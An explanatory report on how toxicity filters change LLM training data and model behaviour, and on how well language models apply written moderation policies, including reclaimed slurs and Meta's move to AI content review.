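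An association measure compares that count with what chance would produce. Half the people in the collection are women, so if gender and occupation were unrelated, about 50 of the 100 engineers would be women. Pointwise mutual information, which the audit of C4 used to measure which terms disappeared most often, expresses the difference as a logarithm:

log₂ [ P(engineer and woman) / (P(engineer) × P(woman)) ] = log₂ [ 0.005 / (0.1 × 0.5) ] = log₂ 0.1 ≈ −3.3

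Women therefore appear among the engineers a tenth as often as they would by chance. For men, the ratio is 1.9 and the result is about +0.9.

The count and the association measure can disagree. Suppose another collection has the same 100 engineers, 5 of them women, but 950 of its 1,000 biographies are about men. Chance would also produce 5 women among the engineers, so the association is log₂ 1, or zero. By this measure the collection has no bias about engineering, because women are as scarce among the engineers as in the collection as a whole. A developer who looked only at associations would miss how few of the biographies are about women.

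Counting is harder when the subject is less obvious than a person's gender. The arrest sentence contributes to a picture of mental illness, which a developer might check by counting how often "mental illness" appears on the same page as "shooting" or "violent". But this would include articles explaining that people with a mental illness are rarely violent, so someone has to read a sample of the pages to interpret the count.

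*Media Bias Detector* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to news by tracking which stories each publisher covers and how it frames them. It leaves readers to decide which differences amount to bias.

### What proportion would be fair?

Counting five women among a collection's 100 profiles of engineers isn't enough to determine how many there should be. If women make up 24% of working engineers in the country the collection describes, adding 25 profiles of women would match that figure, since 30 out of 125 is 24%. Adding 90 instead would make the numbers of women and men equal. If the collection is a history of engineering before 1950, 5% might already be more than women's share of the profession at the time.

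Matching the profession gives an accurate picture of who works in it now. Equal numbers would give girls as many engineers of their own sex to identify with as boys have. Applying Wikipedia's rule about views to people would mean matching the proportions in reliable sources, but if newspapers have mostly written about male engineers, the result might be close to the original 95 to 5. More counting can make the 24% figure more precise, but it can't show that the profession's present make-up is the right target.

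The collection's purpose also matters. If someone asks a model what share of engineers are women, data that matches the profession is useful. But if the model is writing a story about an unnamed engineer and always picks the most likely pronoun, it may write "he" every time, whether 76% or 95% of the engineers in its training data are men. An accurate proportion wouldn't fix that, so a developer who objects to the result might use equal numbers of men and women or change how the model picks its words.

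The same difficulty arises with political balance. Card, Lin and Smith (2018), in *Politifact Language Audit*, looked for differences in how a fact-checking site wrote about Democrats and Republicans, and noted that no established method existed for detecting biased treatment. If such a site rated one party's statements false twice as often, it might be unfair to that party, or the party might have made more false statements. Requiring equal numbers of false ratings would assume that both parties are equally truthful.

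Offence is different because it depends at least partly on how people react. The reporter can say whether the mayor's insult hurt, and a survey can estimate how many readers dislike a word. Asking people about the engineers would show which proportion they prefer, but a majority can prefer an unfair one. Whoever chooses a standard of balance therefore has to justify it, and should do so before counting, or they may be tempted to pick a standard their collection already meets.

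## What filtering does to the model trained on the remaining text

### Whose names disappear

Filters may change the balance of people that a developer has chosen for a collection. To measure this, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They used software to find people's names in the text and match them to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, which gave each person's gender and origin. The samples averaged 128,000 mentions of people, whom the researchers divided into Western and "post-colonial" men and women. They counted minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial.

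| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
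| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The percentages are the share of mentions each filter removed. HateBase is a list of slurs, and FastText and profanity-check are small, free classifiers. The quality classifiers keep pages that resemble Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users recommended.

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. But it removed so few mentions overall that the figures imply women's share fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText classifier, which removed mentions of men more often, raised women's share to 24.7%. Most of the imbalance was therefore already in the web pages before filtering. However, the researchers applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's rule would have removed the whole page for each match.

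Among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five before filtering. So some of the gap comes from filters removing what they were meant to remove. The benchmark counts mentions of people and doesn't measure harm to them. It also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so the person who wrote the picnic sentence wouldn't appear in it.

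In their later audit, Stranisci and colleagues also searched for words such as "transgender". They took sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and checked which filter had flagged each one. The Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged, so these percentages don't show what share of all such mentions a filter would remove. All three guardrails also tended to flag mentions of transgender people more often. A developer who uses both kinds of tool may delete text about a group before training and then block the model's answers about it.

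The filters in the benchmark often flagged different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check caught 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that FastText flagged. The word lists also have different targets, since HateBase mostly matches racist and misogynist terms rather than sexual ones. One of the most common matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", which may often be a first name in sentences about named people. One of the most common for HateBase was "married to", so a filter meant for hate speech would also remove sentences about who someone married.

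The Wikipedia and OpenWebText quality filters both left toxic text slightly more common than before. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as toxic. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the toxic ones. If 1% of the sentences were toxic at the start, about 1.3% would be toxic after the OpenWebText filter.

### Early experiments with filtered training text

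In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They trained one on the whole corpus and the others on what was left after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. They are very strict, since only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more.

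Welbl and colleagues gave each model the openings of sentences from the web and had it write 25 continuations of each. With harmless openings, the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5 was 44% for the unfiltered model and 17% for the most heavily filtered one. With toxic openings, the chances were 87% and 41%. Because Perspective had done both the filtering and the scoring, they also asked people to rate samples, and the raters found the filtered models less toxic too.

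With the strongest measures against toxicity in place, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored as likely toxic were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this as loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of this may be due to training on less text, since the filter removed 78% of the documents.

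Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other group. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, where it was already higher, than for white-aligned tweets. A classifier built on the model's internal representations became slightly worse at recognising toxicity, with its F1 score falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

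Welbl and colleagues also tried keeping all the training text and checking the model's output instead. They scored up to four drafts with a separate classifier and kept one rated harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. With harmless openings, this reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 44% to 5%, a larger reduction than from deleting 78% of the documents. Combining the two methods reduced it to 1%.

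*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem without filtering any pretraining text. The researchers used four methods to make a finished model, GPT-2, less toxic, including further training on harmless comments and using a toxicity classifier to steer its writing. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on harmless tweets with the same content in two dialects. Before the changes, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With a strong setting of one method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high.

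GeDi's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite, so the researchers used a much weaker one when they compared it with the other methods. Steering with a classifier also raised perplexity, roughly doubling it for harmless white-aligned tweets and quadrupling it for tweets mentioning minorities. Crowdworkers found that the models often changed the subject when finishing a tweet that began in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments behind all four methods, because annotators had marked the dialect and the names of minorities as toxic too often and the model learned to avoid both.

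*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compares toxicity filters with quality filters, using models with 1.5 billion weights. The more text the researchers removed from C4 for its Perspective score, the less toxic the model's output became, but the worse the model was at recognising toxic text, even after extra training on that task. The model also got worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.0% on average when the filter had removed 24% of the text. Having less text can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 27% improved the answers by 1.2%.

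When Longpre and colleagues deleted the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic, the resulting models were the best at recognising toxicity. This supports Goldberg's argument for keeping some abuse in the training text.

Quality filtering made the models' output more toxic, which fits the benchmark's finding that such filters keep most toxic text. One reason may be that the quality classifier rates books highly, and books contain more swearing and sex than the other sources. But deleting the highest-quality text also made the output more toxic, so the classifier's high ratings for books can't be the full explanation.

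### Adding 4chan and then steering away from it

These experiments mostly tested models before post-training, but few people now use a model in that state. Li and colleagues asked whether toxic training text still does harm if the developer corrects the model afterwards, and suspected that such text might even help. A model trained on very little abusive text may store the concept of toxicity mixed up with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity disturbs those too.

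Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of C4. They added enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, which combine information from different words and each produce a list of numbers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each head to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's numbers. More heads yielded accurate classifiers in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none.

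They then steered the models using the 30 heads that were best at detecting toxicity. For each head, they worked out which change in its numbers corresponded to less toxic text, then applied that change throughout the model's writing at weak, medium or strong settings. Perspective scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table gives the average score on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities, with the model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

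| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 28.3 (2.72) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 8.2 (2.85) | 2.6 (3.23) |

With steering, the toxicity score was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again above that. Strong steering reduced toxicity the most but also worsened the model's predictions the most, so the fairest comparison is between versions with a similar loss. The 4chan model with weak steering had a lower toxicity score and a lower loss than the C4 model with strong steering.

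The advantage was much smaller on a second set of prompts, taken from ordinary web text. On these prompts, the 4chan model scored 20.1 with weak steering, and the C4 model scored 20.4 with medium steering and a slightly higher loss. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would overestimate the benefit of adding toxic text.

Developers more often correct a model by training it on good answers or on people's preferences between two answers. Adding 10% 4chan text helped only slightly with the first method, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 to 37.6, and helped more with the second, lowering it from 38.9 to 27.5.

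Li and colleagues used small models, took abusive text from a single extreme source, 4chan, and relied on Perspective to score the output, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to apply to larger models. They also didn't test restoring text that a filter had removed. That text includes medical pages and friendly posts by drag queens, which 4chan doesn't represent well.

### Keeping the text and labelling it

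Another option is to label toxic text instead of removing it. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One adds the Perspective score to each text, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. When generating text, the user starts with the label for harmless text. The ToxiGen score fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with the first method and 19.0 with the second, but the score on the web prompts changed little, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

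In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labelling with rewriting. They used language models and a classifier to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They then inserted a warning mark at random points in the harmful pages. When the finished model writes, a program drops the half of its candidate continuations that the warning mark is most likely to follow.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the harm. In one example, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The opening of the conversation replaces the date with "a long time ago" and describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention. Rewriting can keep a subject in the training data but lose or change facts about it.

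To test these measures, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them a little more on school mathematics, which tends to weaken what they have learned about refusing. They measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
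| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning marks | about 8% |

A model trained on only the safest pages was more likely to comply with harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. The timing of the warning marks also mattered. When they added the marks only after ordinary pretraining, about 30% of the requests succeeded. The test requests were for things such as help with hacking or fraud, and a model that refuses those can still be rude, so the results may not apply to insults.

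Both methods depend on the labels. If a classifier marks the drag queens' tweets as toxic, a model trained on the labelled tweets learns to avoid writing like that. But the model can still learn from the text, and a later developer may be able to correct the labels.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping pages that discuss harm and removing only those that promote it. They sorted pages into safe, topical and toxic. An encyclopedia article about race riots is topical, and a page that encourages them is toxic. They gave GPT-4o definitions of these categories and had it label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web collection.

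By these labels, 1.2% of the pages in Common Crawl discuss hate or violence and 0.2% promote it. In C4, the figures are 2.8% and 0.3%. A filter that doesn't distinguish the two would delete several pages of news or history for each page of hate. The labels also suggest that C4's cleaning removed pornography much more effectively than hate. Harmful sexual pages fell from 2.2% of Common Crawl to 0.5% of C4, while the share of pages that promote hate or violence didn't fall.

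The method is weakest on hate and violence, where the distinction matters most. On 491 pages that two specialists had labelled, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.83 for toxic pages of any kind, compared with 0.63 for Perspective. For hate and violence, GPT-4o scored only 0.67. Mendu and colleagues explain that it struggled with pages that merely report a hateful statement, such as a longer version of the mayor sentence. They also trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's labels to process large collections. It scored 0.51 on the same category and made many of the same mistakes. They hadn't yet trained a language model on text filtered in this way, so they couldn't show that such a model would behave better.

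### The case for filtering anyway

Some developers filter because they expect cleaner text to produce a more capable model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the result depends on how much computing power the developer has. They compared a sample of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models learned more from the filtered text. Models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on the unfiltered text, if they went through it enough times, and they even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

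Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ training operations. A model with a trillion weights would have to go through the collection about 700 times to use that many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, so filtering for quality still makes sense for now. But the researchers tested filters for language, repetition and quality, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how toxic they were.

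The better argument for toxicity filters is that they make models less toxic in the judgement of human readers. Welbl and colleagues found this even with prompts in African American English. Human raters gave the unfiltered model's replies an average toxicity of 0.11 out of 1, and the most heavily filtered model's replies 0.02. The filter made the model worse at predicting the dialect, but people who write in it would receive fewer toxic replies. The toxicity estimates are rough because they rest on only 100 replies per model and dialect.

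A mild filter also harms the model's performance much less than a strict one. When Welbl and colleagues filtered at a threshold of 0.2, they removed 15% of the documents, and the chance that the model produced toxic text without a prompt fell from 16% to 9%. Its loss on the least toxic documents rose only from 2.30 to 2.33. Longpre and colleagues removed the 2% of C4 with Perspective scores above 0.95 and found no drop in the model's average performance at answering questions.

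Filtering matters most when the developer can't control what happens after training. A company that runs its own chatbot can steer the model and check each answer, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out those steps. Li and colleagues found that the model trained with 4chan text was the more toxic one until they corrected it. Maini and colleagues found that later safety training can also wear off when models are given extra mathematics training. Their results support dealing with harmful text during pretraining, although deletion was the least successful method.

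### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) states that most pretraining still uses simple filters, such as rules about web addresses and explicit profanity, that remove a small amount of harmful text. But the papers it cites for this are from 2020, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

The few recent reports with any detail describe deletion more often than labelling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the developers deleted sexual content and personal data, and that future filtering will include separate detection for individual harms. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash give each document a safety score, which they could use for more than deletion. The clearest example of keeping flagged text is the slightly older Llama 3. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, its developers detected toxic text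 without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to limit how much filters reduce minorities' presence in the data. One exception was Dolma, the dataset used to train the first Olmo models. Its developers checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

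## Language models that apply a written policy

When a language model applies a written policy, a developer can try to change its verdicts by rewriting a sentence of the policy instead of collecting new labels. The definitions Mendu and colleagues gave GPT-4o for sorting web pages were such a policy.

### From policy to verdict

The model receives a policy and a text to judge. A short policy might be, "Flag text that insults a person or group. Keep text that only reports an insult, and text in which people use a slur about themselves." A capable model should keep the picnic and mayor sentences. It would flag the backhanded compliment only if it worked out what the speaker assumes about that side of town. It would keep the arrest sentence, which is a problem only when there are many like it.

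The answer can take several forms. Google's ShieldGemma, as Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe it, judges whether the text breaks the policy, yes or no. The user doesn't get the answer itself but a score based on how probable each answer was:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.33. The developer still has to choose a threshold, as with Perspective.

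Other models can write out their reasoning before the verdict. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model whose users can switch the reasoning on or off. On policies written for particular situations, switching it on raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about a film.

### Fixed policies and rewritable ones

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on a fixed list of 14 hazards. The model labels each text "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category of any hazard it finds. The hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang point out that this definition, read faithfully, doesn't cover members of a group using a reclaimed slur among themselves.

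WildGuard's rules are harder to inspect. Its developers trained it on 13 kinds of harm, one of which is toxic language and hate speech, but they didn't define that category. The model produces three yes-or-no labels: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. No label gives the kind of harm, so a developer can't tell which rule a text supposedly broke.

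ShieldGemma takes the policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the policy's wording. Its standard policy on hate speech prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed racial slur arguably falls under both rules, so the result depends on which one the model applies.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy from the user. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as two open reasoning models, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights. The tests for *SafePyramid* (2026) put the policy and the required answer format in the developer's instructions, and the conversation to be judged in the user's message, so a developer can replace the policy without changing anything else.

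### The case for written policies

A written policy can state exceptions that no word list could express, such as allowing insults that a journalist is only reporting. People who object to a rule can read it and propose a different one. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people joke, quote and argue, so it may recognise when a speaker is doing these things, whereas a word list can only match words.

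The best evidence comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts by Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then gave several models the full policy, about 3,000 words, and compared the models with Bluesky's existing system, which combines an image classifier, fixed thresholds and human moderators. The table shows the results for posts drawn at random.

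| System | Flags that were correct | Harmful posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's existing system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 (open model) | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |

Gemini 3.5 caught more than five times as many harmful posts as the existing system, but almost half of its flags were wrong. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so the scores are based on fewer than 30 harmful posts. They are also weak evidence of how well the model detects insults, because only three of Bluesky's nine labels are for rude, intolerant or threatening posts. The other six are for sexual material, gore or self-harm.

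With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers had. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Neither the three models in the table nor the existing system flagged any of the posts the researchers had collected from newspapers, universities, governments and similar organisations.

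Models built specifically for safety did worse than general models. With its own list of hazards, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of those organisations' harmless posts. With Bluesky's policy it flagged 4.5%, while the general model Meta built it from flagged 2%. Shieldstral was trained to accept new policies, yet it flagged 34% of the random posts, compared with 10% for the general model it was built from.

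Written-policy models are cheap enough for many uses. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) paid $1.18 per 1,000 short texts for GPT-6 Sol and $0.12 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At those prices, checking the 395 million pages in C4 before word-list filtering would cost about $465,000 with Sol or $47,000 with Luna. The real cost would be higher because web pages are much longer than the test sentences. A developer can save money by training a small model on a large model's verdicts, but the small model that Mendu and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's verdicts repeated many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

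### Three slurs and nine systems

Chance and Chang tested whether models that apply a written policy can recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 300 texts from an earlier collection, IYKYK, in which at least five members of the targeted group had judged each text. A hundred contained the N-word, a hundred contained a slur for gay men, and a hundred contained "bitch". For about 59% of the uses, a majority of the judges had considered the word reclaimed.

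The researchers tested four systems built for moderation: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. They also tested four general models (GPT-4o and three small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights) and used Perspective as a baseline. The general models and Omni-Moderation had to label each use as reclaimed or derogatory and give a reason. The other systems can't make this distinction, so the researchers counted a text as "derogatory" whenever one of them flagged it.

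The systems' scores for agreement with the annotators' majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, where 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for "bitch". For the N-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance, and the best score was 0.04. As a group, the general models did no better or worse than the systems built for moderation.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so a platform that used it on posts would remove all reclaimed uses of these words. Its developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot, however, and tweets are an unusual input for it. Llama Guard 3 also flagged most reclaimed uses of the N-word and the slur for gay men. It labelled both reclaimed and derogatory uses as hate, although its definition of hate doesn't seem to cover the reclaimed ones. Omni-Moderation often gave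 high hate scores to reclaimed uses and scores near zero to derogatory uses of "bitch".

The test is probably harder than a sample of ordinary posts, because 141 of the 300 texts came from DynaHate, whose contributors wrote them to fool hate speech detectors. The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the models were not told this in the first round of tests. A model that treated the author as an outsider using the slur could therefore disagree with the annotators without misreading the text.

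### What one more sentence in the policy changes

In a second round, Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. But the added sentence also made the model less likely to flag derogatory uses. Its violation score fell by 0.06 on average for these and by 0.13 for reclaimed uses.

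The average drop was twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the new sentence did have some of the intended effect. But it hardly did for the N-word, where the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, and for "bitch" the score fell more for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones. Since most of the texts were reclaimed uses, a model that flags less of everything will score better on this test. A program that labelled every text as reclaimed would have an F1 score of

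2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 0.74

That is higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64, and such a program would let all the abuse through.

The general models and Omni-Moderation received longer instructions that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 scores rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and fell for the other two small models. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, with the longer instructions, were right more often than a program that always answered "reclaimed". The longer instructions also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, so some of the improvement may come from that assumption rather than from the definitions.

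The definitions changed the models' reasons more clearly than their verdicts. Without the definitions, the models' explanations cited details such as emoji, hashtags and who had power over whom, but with them the explanations mostly repeated words from the instructions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". Chance and Chang consider it telling that "reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the N-word was derogatory. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method counts words and ignores negation, so an explanation that a use was "not reclamatory" would be counted the same way.

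Published reasons are one of the main attractions of written-policy models, so it matters whether those reasons explain the models' decisions. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Of the policy's 177 rules, 40% were never cited by either model. When the models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. For one crude post about Christ, one model cited intolerance towards Christians and the other cited rude language. A moderator can use these citations to see what the models disagree about, but can't tell from a citation alone whether the rule had any influence on the model's decision.

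Chance and Chang conclude that a visible policy makes a system correctable, but that definitions can't replace knowledge of the context. The second point would hold even for a perfect model, because it would still need to know who is speaking to apply a policy's sentence about reclaimed language. If the text doesn't reveal that, the minimum error for text-only rules applies to a written-policy model as much as to a word list.

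### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other general models in this audit were small and no newer. Paschalides and colleagues tested two much more recent models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on four collections of texts labelled for hate speech. They gave the models each collection's own definition of hate. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Collection | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
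|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (sentences written as tests) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Dynamic (another name for DynaHate) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MHS (comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

HateCheck has 29 kinds of test, and its definition of hate excludes counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Recent models can evidently handle nearly all of the 29 kinds when someone has written a clear example of each. They did much worse on real posts. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Of the posts that annotators had called merely offensive, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% as hate.

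Annotators, not the models, may have made some of these errors. A model can follow the definition and still disagree with a label if the annotator didn't follow it. The researchers took their definition for HateXplain from an earlier paper because they couldn't confirm which one the dataset's annotators had used.

This may also explain why the two studies of written policies differ on whether details help. Paschalides and colleagues compared seven cheaper models with and without the definitions, on all four collections. The definitions clearly improved 8 of the 28 results, clearly worsened another 8, and made no clear difference to the rest. One model had been trained specifically to apply written policies, and the definitions made it worse on three of the four collections. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, more detailed rules helped every model. Their annotators had worked from Bluesky's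 own label definitions, so the models and the people were trying to apply nearly the same policy.

Paschalides and colleagues also tried splitting the policy into separate questions. For HateCheck, they asked whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive, and counted it as hate only if both answers were yes. The separate answers show a reviewer which condition failed. With the backhanded compliment, a model could answer that the remark is insulting but that a side of town isn't a protected characteristic. The remark then wouldn't count as hate speech, so a developer who wanted to remove it would need a broader policy. But splitting the policy usually didn't improve accuracy. On the other three collections, it clearly helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and clearly hurt in 11. GPT-6 Sol's score on HateXplain fell from 0.78 to 0.72.

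None of this work repeats the test on reclaimed slurs with a leading 2026 model. The closest result comes from MultiPRIDE, where a system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.64 in English.

### The choice of system changes the verdict

Two systems can classify the same sentence in opposite ways. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. It used more than 1.3 million sentences that combined 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service.

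Different scores can still lead to the same verdict, because the systems use different scales. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.94 on average with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's. But OpenAI's service appears to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so both averages are above the thresholds.

The systems disagree about positive sentences. Fasching and Lelkes included sentences that call a group great people but name it with a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences scores of 0.86 to almost 1, while OpenAI's service gave them 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Some systems treat the word or the group as decisive, and others the friendly phrase around it. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether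 a slur offends wherever it appears, and a platform adopts a position on this when it chooses a supplier.

The researchers deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so each had to rely on its own. Models seem to agree more when they share a policy. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, another open model, usually gave a post the same label. When the two models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers tried to judge which was right, and they agreed in only 40% of cases. A better model can't resolve such cases if people don't agree on what the policy requires.

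A single model can also be inconsistent. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that language models sometimes changed their verdict on hate speech when the text included signs of the speaker's ethnicity. The rate of change varied by ethnicity and was lower in larger models. Some changes may have been correct, since a verdict sometimes should depend on the speaker, as with reclaimed slurs.

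### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

The largest use of this method is in moderating posts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems were built on large language models. According to Meta, people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also said that in early tests the systems had caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

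AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that title seems to refer to work rather than staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

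In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should keep (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had lost a third to a half of their staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

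Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, 800 in English and 200 in other languages. If the AI makes 600 in English and 270 in other languages on the same posts, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes in other languages rise by 35%. Employees who handle complaints in those languages would see more mistakes than before.

To check Meta's figures, outsiders would need to know what counts as a mistake, how many posts the company tested and who decided the right answer. A fair test would give the AI and human reviewers the same random sample of posts, including posts that neither removed. Judges would then apply the same policy without knowing which decisions were the AI's, and Meta would publish the results by language and type of violation. The employees who complained see many of the failures but few of the correct decisions, so their complaints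 can't show how common the failures are. Meta could test these complaints by publishing how many removals it reversed on appeal, and how long users waited, before and after the change.

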